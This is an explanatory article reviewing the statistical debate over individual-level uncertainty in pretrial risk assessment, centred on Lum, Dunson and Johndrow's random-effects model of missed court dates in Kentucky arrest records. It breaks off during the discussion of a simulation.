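# Lum, Dunson and Johndrow on individual-level uncertainty in criminal justice risk assessment

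## The dispute over individual risk estimates, 2007 to 2017

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that turns facts about a person into an estimated probability, or a score, for a future event. US courts use such tools in decisions such as whether to release someone before trial. In *Closer than they appear*, Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2021) asked how much people in the same risk group differ in their own probability of the event. They studied failure to appear (FTA), meaning a missed court date, and not new crimes. Using Kentucky arrest records, which include many people more than once, they found differences so large that nobody could tell most of these people apart with confidence. Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2022) published the final version in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*.

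Lum, Dunson and Johndrow's question came out of an argument among psychologists and statisticians, ongoing since 2007, about whether it is valid to apply a probability estimated from a group to one of its members.

### From facts about a person to a risk group

The Vera Institute of Justice had a "point scale" for release before trial as early as the 1960s. To build a risk assessment instrument, developers take a set of past cases and record the outcome of each, along with covariates, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as the person's age, pending charges and earlier missed appointments. A regression model then gives each covariate a weight, and the weighted sum, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, is the estimated probability of the outcome. Some developers restrict the weights to whole numbers so that staff can add up the points by hand.

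Judges often see something coarser than that. Policy-makers choose cut-offs, and everyone whose estimate falls between two neighbouring cut-offs forms a risk group, identified by a number or a label such as "medium-high". In New York City, defendants in the top group of one instrument were ineligible for supervised release. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky uses, groups people separately by their risk of missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. Courts elsewhere often look up the results in a matrix that recommends conditions of release.

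Suppose 35% of the people in a risk group miss court. Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, treat this group rate as the average of the members' individual probabilities. An individual probability is one person's own chance of the outcome, and it may differ between people with identical covariates. The group rate doesn't show how widely these probabilities vary. Everyone in the group might have a probability close to 35%, or, in an illustration from Lum and colleagues, a quarter of the members might have a probability below 20% and another quarter a probability above 50%. A judge who would detain people with a 35% chance of missing court might hesitate on learning that one in four of them has a chance below 20%, even if nobody can say which ones.

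A risk assessment instrument assigns the group's rate to every member of the group. Imrey and Dawid call this an individualized risk, meaning the rate among similar people applied to one person as if it were that person's own probability. They attribute much of the confusion in this field to phrases like "her risk", which present a number derived entirely from other people's records as the woman's own.

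### The claim that individual estimates are useless

In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke, psychologists at universities in Canada and Scotland, argued that these risk estimates are too imprecise to use on individuals. Their main example was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which sorts violent offenders into nine categories, from lowest score to highest. Its data covered 618 offenders, 192 of whom committed another violent act after release. Of the 116 people in the fifth category, 41 (35%) did so.

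Those 116 people are a sample, and another 116 with similar scores would have produced a somewhat different share. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true group rate in a stated share of samples, usually 95%. Hart, Michie and Cooke used a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

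Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.35 and n = 116, the range runs from 0.27 to 0.44. Nobody disputes that calculation. But the three psychologists also used the formula to get a margin of error for a single person, setting n = 1 and leaving p at 0.35. This moves the midpoint to 0.47 and widens the range to between 0.03 and 0.91. They took this to mean that an individual in category five could have almost any probability of reoffending, and concluded that errors of this size "render the test results virtually meaningless".

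Setting n = 1 gives a similarly wide range for every category. The range is 0 to 0.79 in category one, where nobody reoffended, and 0.21 to 1 in category nine, where everybody did. The terms in z outweigh the data, so the width of these ranges depends very little on how well the VRAG works.

The psychologists gave the example of a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Their method gives an interval of 74% to 76% for 10,000 deals and 12% to 99% for a single deal. But because the contents of the deck are known, the probability of winning a single deal is exactly 75%, with no margin of error, even though the player cannot know the outcome. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, objected that the example confuses a person's confidence about a yes-or-no outcome with the probability of that outcome.

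Mossman and Sellke (2007) had objected from the start. In *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, they wrote that the formula is meaningless with 1 in place of n when the estimate came from n people, and asked what "individual risk" could refer to if all anyone knows about a man is his risk category. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) chose to "plead guilty" to some of the charges but denied that they mattered. They argued that the margins for individuals, if not large, are "either unknown or incalculable", and that a responsible professional should not rely on the estimates in that case either. This argument is better than their original one because it does not depend on the misused formula, and because its premise, that nobody could calculate the margins from the existing data, is close to what their harshest critics later proved.

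Hart and Cooke (2013), in *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, tried again with a standard method. They used logistic regression to build a new instrument from a follow-up of 90 adult male sex offenders, and found "very large margins of error" for individuals. They concluded that without major advances in understanding the causes of violence, no such tool could estimate a person's probability with reasonable precision. They also doubted that courts could admit the estimates under *Daubert*, the American standard for scientific evidence. Mossman quotes two practitioners who found the argument persuasive and advised colleagues not to report individual estimates.

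### One outcome per person

In a 2015 commentary in *Statistics and Public Policy*, Imrey, a biostatistician, and Dawid, a statistician, sought to remove the argument from the debate altogether. Their central point about Wilson's formula is that it estimates the rate in category five, whatever the value of n. With n = 116, it describes how precisely data from 116 people can estimate that rate. Using a smaller n shows how precisely fewer people's data could estimate the same rate, but doesn't make the formula describe a particular man.

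Also, no sample can have n = 1 and p = 0.35, since 35% of one person would have to reoffend. A real sample of one gives either 0 or 1, and even then the formula can fall short of its stated 95% coverage. Suppose the true rate is 20%. If the person does not reoffend, the interval is 0 to 0.79, which contains the true rate. If he does, the interval is 0.21 to 1, which misses it. Since he has an 80% chance of not reoffending, the interval contains the true rate 80% of the time.

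Imrey and Dawid also found fault with the later attempts. In 2010 Cooke and Michie had borrowed a formula from linear regression, which predicts quantities that vary continuously around an average. That formula requires a separate measure of how widely individual results scatter, and a yes-or-no outcome has none, because its scatter follows entirely from its probability. Hart and Cooke had printed their computer code, which showed Imrey and Dawid that the supposed individual margins were ordinary confidence intervals for the group of people with a given score. The intervals were wide because the model fitted four variables to 90 men, only 16 of whom had a further investigation, charge or conviction. Rerunning the code with each man counted ten or a hundred times would test this, because intervals that reflected real differences between people would not narrow just because the sample grew.

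Hart, Michie and Cooke had also objected that the group intervals overlapped so much that the VRAG's nine categories showed only three distinct levels of risk. Imrey and Dawid fitted a single curve through all nine, so that each category's estimate draws on the trend across the others. The interval for category five narrowed to 0.27 to 0.35, and five levels became distinct by Hart, Michie and Cooke's own criterion, so the problem with the group estimates was mostly one of sample size.

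When each person contributes only one yes-or-no outcome, the data depend only on the group's rate of reoffending, so no formula can use them to show how individual risks vary around that rate. In a very large group where 60% of people reoffend, everyone might have the same 60% risk, with chance deciding each outcome. Or the outcomes might be fixed in advance, with 60% of people certain to reoffend and 40% certain not to. In either case, if two people are picked at random, both reoffend with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, exactly one does with probability 0.48, and neither does with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Even a sample of two million could not distinguish the two cases.

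Observing each person more than once helps distinguish outcomes that are fixed in advance from a 60% risk that everyone shares. Imrey and Dawid suppose five observations of each of ten people. If outcomes are fixed, every person produces five identical results. If everyone shares the 60% risk, a given person does so with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, about 9%, so most people show a mixture. Even two observations per person would help. Provided that one result does not influence the next, the share of people who reoffend both times equals the square of the group rate plus the variance of the individual probabilities. This share is 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 if everyone shares the risk, and 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 if outcomes are fixed. Only the variance term differs, so all the evidence about individual differences comes from how much like results cluster within the same person.

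Imrey and Dawid also described the model that such data would need, a mixed effects logistic regression. It treats each person's results as flips of that person's own weighted coin and assumes that the differences among people with the same score follow a bell curve. With repeated observations, an analyst can estimate the width of the curve and use it to calculate a legitimate interval for one person's own probability. Doctors could do this for migraines or epileptic seizures. For violence, they considered it "neither possible nor desirable", since it would mean repeatedly leaving a dangerous person unimpeded to see what happens. The closest example they could cite was a project in which researchers interviewed 132 mentally ill people every week about recent events in their lives, including violence. Courts have no such data on the people who come before them.

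The 2007 intervals were worthless, but no one else had a valid interval for individual risk either, and Imrey and Dawid thought the instruments could do much good without one. Lum and colleagues accept the statistical criticism, calling the original arguments "ill-formulated", but they still hold that a court that acts on an individual's probability ought to know how uncertain it is. Missed court dates also differ from the violence considered in the earlier work, because repeated observations of the same people already existed. Police arrest many of the same people again, courts release them again, and officials record each time whether they appeared in court.

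### What an individual risk is

Having the right data does not settle what an individual probability means. In *On Individual Risk*, first published in *Synthese* in 2017, Dawid (2018) reviews the main interpretations of probability and finds all of them unsatisfactory for defining individual risk.

One of his examples is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, but the rate changes when smoking is added, and again with diet and exercise. There is no obvious place to stop, and adding enough details leaves a group that contains only Sam, with no rate to look up. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has practical effects. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, cites a comparison of two models of death in intensive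 care on 11,320 patients. The models were about equally accurate overall, and on average their estimates differed by one percentage point, but for about a fifth of the patients they differed by more than twenty. Stern adds a toy case of six patients, three of whom have the event. There are nine ways to divide them into a high-risk half with two events and a low-risk half with one. All nine are equally accurate, yet no patient is in the same half every time.

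Dawid makes more progress by starting from the forecasts instead of the groups. Suppose forecasters have the same information about each person, and their forecasts must match the observed frequencies in every subset that this information can identify. Any two forecasters who meet this standard must agree in the long run. If they know only a person's VRAG category, their forecast must be the category's rate, and individualized risk and individual risk are the same. A forecaster who knows more will give people in the same category different forecasts, which will vary around that rate. A person's risk is therefore always relative to the information used. Dawid sees no value in speculating about deeper risks that nobody can observe, but he says that anyone who has deeper information should use it. A defendant's own record of kept and missed court dates seems to be information of this kind.

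In his essay, Dawid also warns against inferring stable personal tendencies from repeated outcomes. Suppose an urn holds one red and one green ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Over many draws the share of red settles at some value, but that value varies widely between urns, as if each had its own built-in probability. The urns all started out identical, and they diverged because each draw made that colour more likely to be drawn again. Dawid notes that criminal careers might work this way, with each offence making the next more likely. If missing court once makes a person more likely to miss it again, repeated records will show clustering that did not come from any lasting difference between people.

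Dawid still thinks it would be "too extreme" to abandon the idea of individual risk. To assess Cain, a prisoner up for parole, he would consider everything he knew about Cain and about people like and unlike him, then name the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act within 24 months. This treats probability as a personal degree of belief, as Lum and colleagues do for their own model. In Dawid's view, Cain has no true risk to compare the number with, so other people should trust it to the extent that Dawid's earlier forecasts matched what happened. He would also let the law restrict a forecaster to a few simple facts, which makes the forecasts less specific but easier to get right, and he regards the existing instruments as attempts to do that.

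## The Kentucky data and the model, 2021 to 2022

Kentucky had the repeated observations on missed court dates that Imrey and Dawid considered necessary. As DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues explain in *The Public Safety Assessment* (2018), the state banned commercial bail bonds in 1976 and became one of the few with a statewide pretrial service. A single agency therefore keeps the records of people arrested more than once, even if the arrests were in different counties.

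Lum and colleagues described their data and model in the preprint of February 2021. Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the PSA, funded the work. The abstract of the journal version, published in April 2022, reports the same findings in almost the same words. The only notable change is that "some future behavior" became "some future event", with missed court dates and re-arrest as examples. The outcome studied was still missed court dates.

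### The arrest records

The records cover everyone arrested and booked in Kentucky from July 2009 to the end of 2018, nearly 1.5 million arrests. After each arrest, pretrial staff recorded the person's age, criminal history and past missed court dates. The information they recorded changed in June 2014, so Lum and colleagues dropped the earlier records, which left about 611,000 arrests. Lum and colleagues attribute the change to a new risk assessment model. But judges had been using the PSA since July 2013, according to the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014), so the cause was probably a mid-2014 revision of the PSA, which DeMichele and colleagues mention.

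People who stay in jail until their case ends cannot miss court, so Lum and colleagues kept only the arrests after which the person was free for at least part of the case. This left about 463,000 arrests and removed roughly a quarter. The removal was not random, because judges choose whom to release. The results describe people whom Kentucky's courts released, and those who stayed in jail might have behaved differently.

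The arrests from 2018, 13% of the total, formed the test set, and the rest were used to train the model. Late in 2017, Kentucky moved risk assessment to a specialized unit that checked more thoroughly for past missed court dates, so the test records differ somewhat from the training records.

In 20.7% of the arrests, the person failed to appear. An arrest counts as a failure to appear if the person missed even one appointment in any of the related cases, so someone who kept nine appointments and overslept on the tenth counts the same as someone who absconded. Lum and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but other studies use the same definition, and Kentucky could not supply data on the appointments that people kept. The definition also makes people with long cases look less reliable. If two people each have a 5% chance of missing any given appointment, independently of the others, the one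 with two appointments has a 10% chance of failing to appear and the one with eight has a 34% chance.

The PSA predicts missed court dates from four facts: a pending charge, any earlier conviction, missed dates in the past two years and older missed dates. Lum and colleagues used covariates that cover these and add the person's age, whether the current charge involves violence or domestic violence, earlier violent charges, past incarceration, and whether a warrant was already out for a missed court date. The covariates do not include housing, work, transport or county.

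About 142,000 people appear only once in the training data, and most of the others appear only a few times. Even so, roughly 260,000 of the 400,000 training arrests are of people who appear at least twice.

### A probability for each person

An ordinary regression gives two people with the same covariates the same probability, because the formula doesn't account for any other differences between them. An analyst can calculate an interval around that probability, but it reflects only uncertainty about the weights and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Lum and colleagues note that Scurich and John, who offered Bayesian intervals for individuals in 2012, likewise assumed that everyone in a risk group has the same probability.

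The Kentucky model adds a term for the person:

P = Φ(μ + τθᵢ + xβ)

P is the probability that person i fails to appear after a particular arrest. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It turns any number into a probability, the share of the area under the curve to the left of that number, so Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(−0.84) is 0.20. The symbol x stands for the covariates at the time of the arrest, β for their weights, and μ for a constant that sets the overall level.

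The remaining term, τθᵢ, is the person's random effect, which measures how far their tendency to miss court lies above or below what their covariates predict. Each θᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution and stays the same at every arrest. Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of the random effects, so a larger tau means people with the same covariates differ more. If tau were zero, the formula would reduce to an ordinary regression. A person's probability can change from one arrest to the next only through the covariates, for example because of a new pending charge.

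Lum and colleagues estimated tau at about 0.45. The preprint does not translate this into a range of probabilities for people with the same covariates, but the range can be calculated from the formula. If a group's covariates imply a median probability of 0.20, μ + xβ is −0.84. For 95% of the group, θᵢ lies between −1.96 and 1.96, so with a tau of 0.45 their probabilities run from Φ(−0.84 − 0.88) to Φ(−0.84 + 0.88), or from about 0.04 to 0.52. Half of the whole group falls between 0.13 and 0.30. With a tau of 0.10, the 95% range would be 0.15 to 0.26.

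Repeated arrests make it possible to estimate tau because the same person's results tend to be alike, which is the clustering that Imrey and Dawid described. In the example with a tau of 0.45, the average probability is 0.22, slightly above the median. If all these people had exactly that probability, 4.9% of them would miss court after both of two arrests. The differences between them raise the share to 6.5%. Among people with identical covariates, someone who missed court the first time would have a 29% chance of missing it the second time, compared with 20% for someone who appeared.

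### Fitting the model

Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown is before the data are considered. For μ and the weights, Lum and colleagues chose normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 9. They had put the covariates on a common scale, on which even a weight of six would be very large, so these priors allow all realistic values. The prior for tau is the positive half of a standard normal curve, which peaks at zero and so allows the differences between people to be small.

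Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the possible values given the data. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior distribution. When the interval is for an individual's probability, there is a 95% chance, given the model and the data, that the person's probability lies within it. Hart, Michie and Cooke had tried to get this kind of statement from Wilson's formula.

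No simple formula gives the posterior distribution, so Lum and colleagues drew samples from it with a Gibbs sampler. This algorithm updates one set of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. For each arrest, it draws a hidden score, which is positive if the person missed court and negative if not. Given these scores, it updates tau, μ, each person's θᵢ and the weights in turn, then starts again. They ran 20,000 rounds and discarded the first 5,000, in which the starting values could still affect the results. They wrote their own sampler because general-purpose software was too slow for hundreds of thousands of people with only a few arrests each.

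One of the sampler's formulas shows why a few arrests reveal little about a person. Before any outcome is observed, the variance of θᵢ is 1. If the hidden scores could be observed, the variance would fall to 1/(1 + nτ²) after n arrests. With τ = 0.45, that is 0.83 after one arrest and 0.50 after five. Courts see only whether the person appeared, which is less informative than the score, so the uncertainty falls more slowly.

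The posterior distribution of tau was fairly narrow. To check whether uncertainty about tau, μ and the weights contributed much to the uncertainty about individuals, Lum and colleagues considered a hypothetical person with the median value of every covariate and no recorded outcomes. They calculated the distribution of that person's probability twice, once including the uncertainty about tau, μ and the weights and once fixing them at their estimates. The two distributions were virtually the same, so adding more people to the data would not narrow the range. New covariates might, if they explained why apparently similar people behave differently. Lum and colleagues also allow that people may vary this much even after courts have collected everything they legally and feasibly can.

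### How far to trust tau

To test the assumption that the random effects follow a bell curve, Lum and colleagues replaced the curve with a mixture of 30 classes, each with its own level, and estimated the levels and the share of people in each class from the data. The sampler almost never used more than 20 classes, so 30 were enough. The results barely changed, except that slightly more people had high probabilities, which made individuals somewhat harder to tell apart. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) argues more generally that a wrong choice of shape may do little harm in such models.

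The model also combines the covariates in a simple weighted sum. If a pending charge mattered more for young people than for old ones, for example, the sum would not capture this, and the effect could appear in the model as a difference in personal tendency. Lum and colleagues reply that more complex tools predict about as well as simple ones. They also kept the standard form so that any new result would come from the random effects and not from other changes to the model.

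That reply does not cover lasting influences that the records leave out, such as the practices of the local court. Emanuel and Ho (2022), in *Tripping through Hoops*, report an experiment in a county court outside this dataset, in which text-message reminders cut missed hearings by 39% from a base rate of 21%. If some Kentucky counties did more than others to get people to court, people arrested repeatedly in those counties would seem to have a stronger personal tendency to appear. Part of tau may therefore reflect differences between places. That would have little effect on predictions of whether someone will appear, but it would considerably weaken the case for calling the difference personal.

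Another difficulty is that past missed court dates are a covariate and may also be the outcomes of earlier arrests in the same data. Lum and colleagues defend the covariate by noting that it also counts missed traffic hearings and missed dates in other jurisdictions, which the outcome excludes. When they refitted the model without it, the findings were similar but "much less optimistic" about the tools, because the remaining covariates were less predictive.

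But keeping the covariate conflicts with the model's assumption that θᵢ has the same distribution whatever a person's covariates are. People with a strong tendency to miss court will usually have missed more dates before their first arrest in the data. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* warns that such a link can seriously bias the estimated effect of the covariate. In Kentucky, the weight on past missed dates has probably absorbed some of the personal tendency, in which case tau understates how much people differ overall.

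Lum and colleagues regard the assumption that θᵢ is constant as their main limitation. A person's tendency to miss court may change when they find work, lose their home or stop drinking. They respond that there are too few arrests per person to support a more flexible model, and that added complexity "would likely only serve to increase the inferred level of variability across individuals". This is only partly convincing. If a person's tendency drifts, old outcomes are less informative about the present, and uncertainty about that person's current probability does grow. But the lasting differences between people, which tau is supposed to measure, could turn out smaller.

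A statewide trend in missed court appearances, for example, could inflate tau. *The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022), which analyses 1,487,107 Kentucky bookings from 2009 to 2018, found that 13.4% of released people missed court before the state adopted the PSA and 19.9% afterwards. The rate had been rising for some time, and the study did not attribute the rise to the PSA. Since the Kentucky model has no covariate for the year, people whose arrests all came early would look more reliable than people whose arrests came late. Adding a term for the year would make the model more complex and probably reduce tau slightly.

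### Whether one missed date leads to another

*Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Nagin and Paternoster, 2000) reviews two explanations criminologists have long had for why the same people keep offending. One is that people differ in lasting ways. The other, called state dependence, is that an event such as contact with the justice system changes what a person does next. Dawid's urns are an example of state dependence, and missed court dates could be another, if someone who misses one stays away from the next for fear of arrest on a warrant.

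The two explanations are hard to separate statistically. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026), an econometric paper that also assumes stable types of people, acknowledges that state dependence or changing types would produce persistence that its method attributes to stable differences. The Kentucky model can capture some state dependence, because a missed date can raise the count of past missed dates at the next arrest, and with it the predicted probability. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the term "feedback process" for past outcomes affecting later ones through the covariates. But the Kentucky model groups recent missed dates into none, one or two, and three or more, so it can't register a change from one to two, and any effect of the extra missed date could be mistaken for personal tendency. Refitting the model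 without past missed dates does not distinguish the two explanations, because the apparent differences between people would grow under both.

Emanuel and Ho's experiment is indirect evidence against one form of state dependence. They randomly assigned 31,372 people with traffic, municipal or misdemeanor cases to get reminders or no reminders, which let them estimate the effect of missing court itself. In cases where a missed hearing led to a warrant, they found that missing it did not cause more new cases or jail bookings. But they did not test whether one missed hearing causes another, and police in that area generally did not actively pursue such warrants.

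The Kentucky data might allow a more direct test of the assumption that each person's tendency to miss court dates is constant. Among people with three arrests and unchanged covariates, a constant tendency would make "missed, missed, appeared" as common as "missed, appeared, missed". If one missed date led to the next, consecutive misses would be more common. The test could reject the assumption, though *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* cautions that a rejection would not identify the cause. The preprint does not report such a test.

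Whether the differences are lasting matters most for people at their first arrest. If they are, people whose covariates imply a median probability of 0.20 already have individual probabilities ranging from about 0.04 to 0.52. If the differences develop only as one missed court date leads to another, these people might all start close to 0.20.

### Whether repeat arrestees can stand for the rest

The estimate of tau comes almost entirely from people with at least two arrests, but the model also applies it to the 142,000 people with only one. This is safe if the number of arrests is unrelated to a person's tendency to miss court. When the two are related, statisticians call this informative cluster size. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* lists Dunson among those who had earlier used this definition.

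In Kentucky, how often people appear in the data is very likely related to how likely they are to miss court. Missing court can lead to a warrant, and an arrest on that warrant adds another entry, so people who often miss court will tend to appear more often. If people with a single arrest are more alike than people with several, a tau of 0.45 overstates the differences among people with a single arrest. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* cites authors who expect serious consequences from ignoring such a relationship, but it offers some reassurance about this mistake, as it does about assuming the wrong shape. The records of people with a single arrest can't show whether they are more alike, but Lum and colleagues could have estimated tau separately for people with two arrests and people with five or more. Similar values in both groups would have made it easier to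 believe that the same value holds for people with one.

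## What the study found about groups and individuals

### Average rates in the six groups

Lum and colleagues tested their model on arrests from 2018, which they had held out of the training data. Among people with a PSA score of one, 8% missed court. The share rose with each score to 36% at five, and was also 36% at six. For scores one to five, the 95% confidence intervals extend only about a percentage point either side of the observed rate, and none overlap. The group averages therefore differ clearly, except between scores five and six.

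Earlier Kentucky data did not show this tie. In the table, the rates for the second half of 2013 come from the Arnold Foundation, and the rates for the longer period that includes those months come from DeMichele and colleagues. The last two columns come from Lum and colleagues.

| PSA score | Missed court, July–December 2013 | Missed court, July 2013–December 2014 | Missed court, 2018 | Model's prediction for 2018 |
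|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 7.5% | 8% | 10% |
| 2 | 8% | 9.7% | 12% | 13% |
| 3 | 11% | 13.9% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 17% | 19.8% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 26.5% | 36% | 36% |
| 6 | 30% | 32.1% | 36% | 41% |

People with the same score missed court at different rates in different years. In 2018, people with a score of three missed court about as often as people with a score of four had in 2013. The revision of the PSA and changes in how Kentucky kept its records may explain part of this difference.

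The last two columns of the table show the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates observed among people given those predictions. Lum and colleagues kept the weights and tau at their values from the training data but updated each person's random effect whenever a new outcome became known, so the prediction for someone's second arrest of 2018 took account of what happened after the first. Lum and colleagues judged the calibration "quite good", and for scores two to five the predictions are within about a percentage point of the observed rates.

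The model predicted that 41% of group six would miss court, but only 36% did. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the upper end of the confidence interval for the observed rate is 38%. A more likely explanation is the specialized unit that took over risk assessment in late 2017. If its staff found old missed court dates that their predecessors would have overlooked, people's scores and predicted probabilities would have risen even though they were no more likely to miss court.

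Good calibration does not confirm the estimate of tau, because an ordinary regression, which assumes that tau is zero, could match the average rates of six large groups just as well.

Lum and colleagues also used their own model's predictions to sort people into groups. One version had six groups, the same sizes as the PSA's. Half of the people in the top group missed court, compared with 36% in the PSA's top group, so the records contain useful information that the PSA doesn't use. The model gave the most weight to an outstanding warrant for a missed court date, which is not one of the PSA's four facts, and it also used each person's earlier outcomes. In another version, a clustering algorithm set the boundaries by grouping similar predictions, and the share of people who missed court ranged from 7% to 40% across the groups.

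DeMichele and colleagues used a statistic called the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the PSA ranks people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who appeared, counting ties as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.50, and the PSA's score for missed court dates had an AUC of 0.646. That is just high enough to count as "good" by the conventions of criminal justice research.

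### The spread inside a group

The records show some of the variation within a group. In DeMichele and colleagues' data, 11.4% of black defendants with a score of one missed court, compared with 6.7% of white defendants with the same score. At scores of three and above, they found no statistically significant difference.

Most of the variation that Lum and colleagues found is not visible in this way. In every group, individual probabilities were spread far from the group's average. Under the model's formula, if people with identical covariates have an average probability of 18%, 95% of them have individual probabilities between about 3% and 45%. If the average is 36%, the range is about 10% to 69%.

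The calculation for the hypothetical median person showed that uncertainty about tau, μ and the weights adds almost nothing to these wide ranges. A shortage of data therefore does not explain them.

Lum and colleagues then asked how often a person's own probability falls within the range for their assigned group. For the PSA's groups, they set the boundaries halfway between the observed rates of neighbouring groups. The chance of being in the right range was 0.25 for the PSA's groups, 0.32 for the model's groups of the same sizes, and 0.39 for the groups chosen by clustering. The model's groups had an advantage because Lum and colleagues used the same predictions to set the ranges and to assign people to groups.

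People at the two ends of the PSA scale were more often in the right range. Someone in group one had a 0.61 chance of being in the right range and a 0.09 chance of having a probability high enough for groups four to six. Someone in group six had a 0.56 chance of being in the right range and a 0.17 chance of having a probability low enough for groups one to three. But the counts and rates that DeMichele and colleagues give imply that only about 18% of released defendants had a score of one and 3% a score of six. If the shares were similar in 2018, the chance of being in the right range must have averaged only about 0.16 in the four middle groups.

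These figures are low partly because the middle groups cover narrow ranges. Group two covers probabilities from about 0.11 to 0.15, so a member whose own probability is 0.16 counts as misplaced even though the error hardly matters. Group six, by contrast, extends all the way to 1. If Lum and colleagues used the 2018 rates, group five's upper boundary was 0.36, which is also its average, so many of its typical members would have counted as belonging to group six.

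The width of the ranges is only part of the explanation. For someone with no recorded outcomes and a predicted probability of 0.13, near the middle of group two's range, the chance that their own probability lies in the narrow range from 0.11 to 0.15 is about 16% with a tau of 0.45 and about 66% with a tau of 0.10. Regardless of group boundaries, with a tau of 0.45, a person's own probability is within five percentage points of the prediction about 41% of the time for a prediction of 0.13 and 27% of the time for a prediction of 0.26.

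### Whether people are "indistinguishable"

For each arrest, Lum and colleagues calculated a 95% credible interval for the person's probability of missing court. They then looked for two sets of arrests where every interval in the lower set fell below every interval in the upper set. They put an arrest in the lower set if its whole interval was below 0.25 and in the upper set if its whole interval was above 0.25. Only 7% of arrests qualified for either set, because the intervals for the other 93% crossed 0.25.

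If someone has no recorded outcomes, the interval stays below 0.25 only when the predicted probability is under about 8%, and above 0.25 only when it is over about 57%. Few qualified because the average predictions for the PSA's groups fall between these thresholds, ranging from 10% to 41%.

From results like these, Lum and colleagues conclude that most individuals are "effectively indistinguishable from one another". In their abstract, they write that risk groups create distinctions among people who are "not meaningfully different" in their likelihood of missing court. The second phrase is misleading, because a large tau means that people differ a great deal. Courts lack a reliable way to tell which people have the high probabilities. In a summary quoted on a web page whose title begins *New study shows that individual variety within risk lables*, Lum more mildly called the labels "fairly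 weak indicators" of an individual's probability, which means they still carry some information.

Overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two quantities differ. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common errors, describes two averages with 95% confidence intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. The intervals overlap, but a direct test of the difference gives a P value of 0.03, which most researchers would count as evidence that the averages differ. Credible intervals have the same problem. If two people's values follow independent bell curves of equal width, their 95% intervals overlap until the chance that one value is higher than the other reaches about 99.7%.

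Lum and colleagues acknowledge that comparing people in pairs "may result in larger separable groups". They do not report such a comparison, but their formula is enough for a simple one. Take two people with no recorded outcomes, one with a predicted probability of 0.36 and the other with 0.18. These are the observed rates in groups five and three. A prediction is an average over everyone with the same covariates, so the first step is to find the middle of the bell curve that produces this average. If m stands for μ + xβ, then

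average probability = Φ(m ÷ √(1 + τ²))

*Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) proves an equivalent result for models of this type. With a tau of 0.45, the square root is 1.097, so an average of 0.36 requires an m of −0.39, and an average of 0.18 requires an m of −1.00.

Each person's own value is m plus a random effect with a standard deviation of 0.45. The difference between the two people's values therefore has a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.45 × √2, or 0.64. If this difference is above zero, the person with the higher prediction also has the higher individual probability. The chance of that is Φ(0.61 ÷ 0.64), or about 83%, even though the two intervals, 10% to 69% and 3% to 45%, overlap heavily.

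Other pairs follow from the same steps:

| Predictions compared | Chance that the person with the higher prediction has the higher individual probability |
|---|---|
| 0.26 and 0.18 | 68% |
| 0.36 and 0.26 | 69% |
| 0.36 and 0.18 | 83% |
| 0.36 and 0.12 | 92% |
| 0.36 and 0.08 | 96% |

Neighbouring groups are hard to separate because almost one pair in three is ranked in the wrong order. But two people with predictions as far apart as 0.36 and 0.08 can be distinguished, even though their 95% intervals overlap.

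These percentages depend on tau, and there are reasons to doubt its exact estimate. For predictions of 0.36 and 0.18, the chance of the right order would be 91% if tau were 0.30 and 78% if it were 0.60. The percentages apply only to people with exactly these predictions. Members of a PSA group also differ in their covariates, so the chance of the right order would be somewhat lower than 83% for two people drawn at random, one from group five and one from group three.

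An instrument can also rank two people's probabilities correctly and still be wrong about which of them will miss court. Suppose two people have individual probabilities of missing court of exactly 0.36 and 0.18, and only one of them does. That person will be the one with the higher probability only 72% of the time. Even perfect knowledge of individual probabilities would leave this much to chance, which is one reason an instrument's AUC can be low even when it ranks most pairs correctly by probability.

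### More arrests or better covariates

Observing the same people more often would narrow their intervals, but slowly. In the Kentucky data, Lum and colleagues found that the average interval remained wide even for people with several earlier arrests, and was widest for people in group six. This is partly because Φ is steeper where its value is near 0.50 than where it is near 0. The same uncertainty about a person's tendency gives a range of 1% to 25% around an average of 8%, but one of 10% to 69% around an average of 36%.

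To see how many observations would be enough, Lum, Dunson and Johndrow simulated a person whose true probability of missing court is 0.20. The covariates predict this probability perfectly, so the person's random effect is zero, but the model has to estimate that effect from the outcomes. They generated outcomes for up to 1,000 arrests, repeated the simulation 1,000 times and calculated the average length of the credible interval after each number of arrests.

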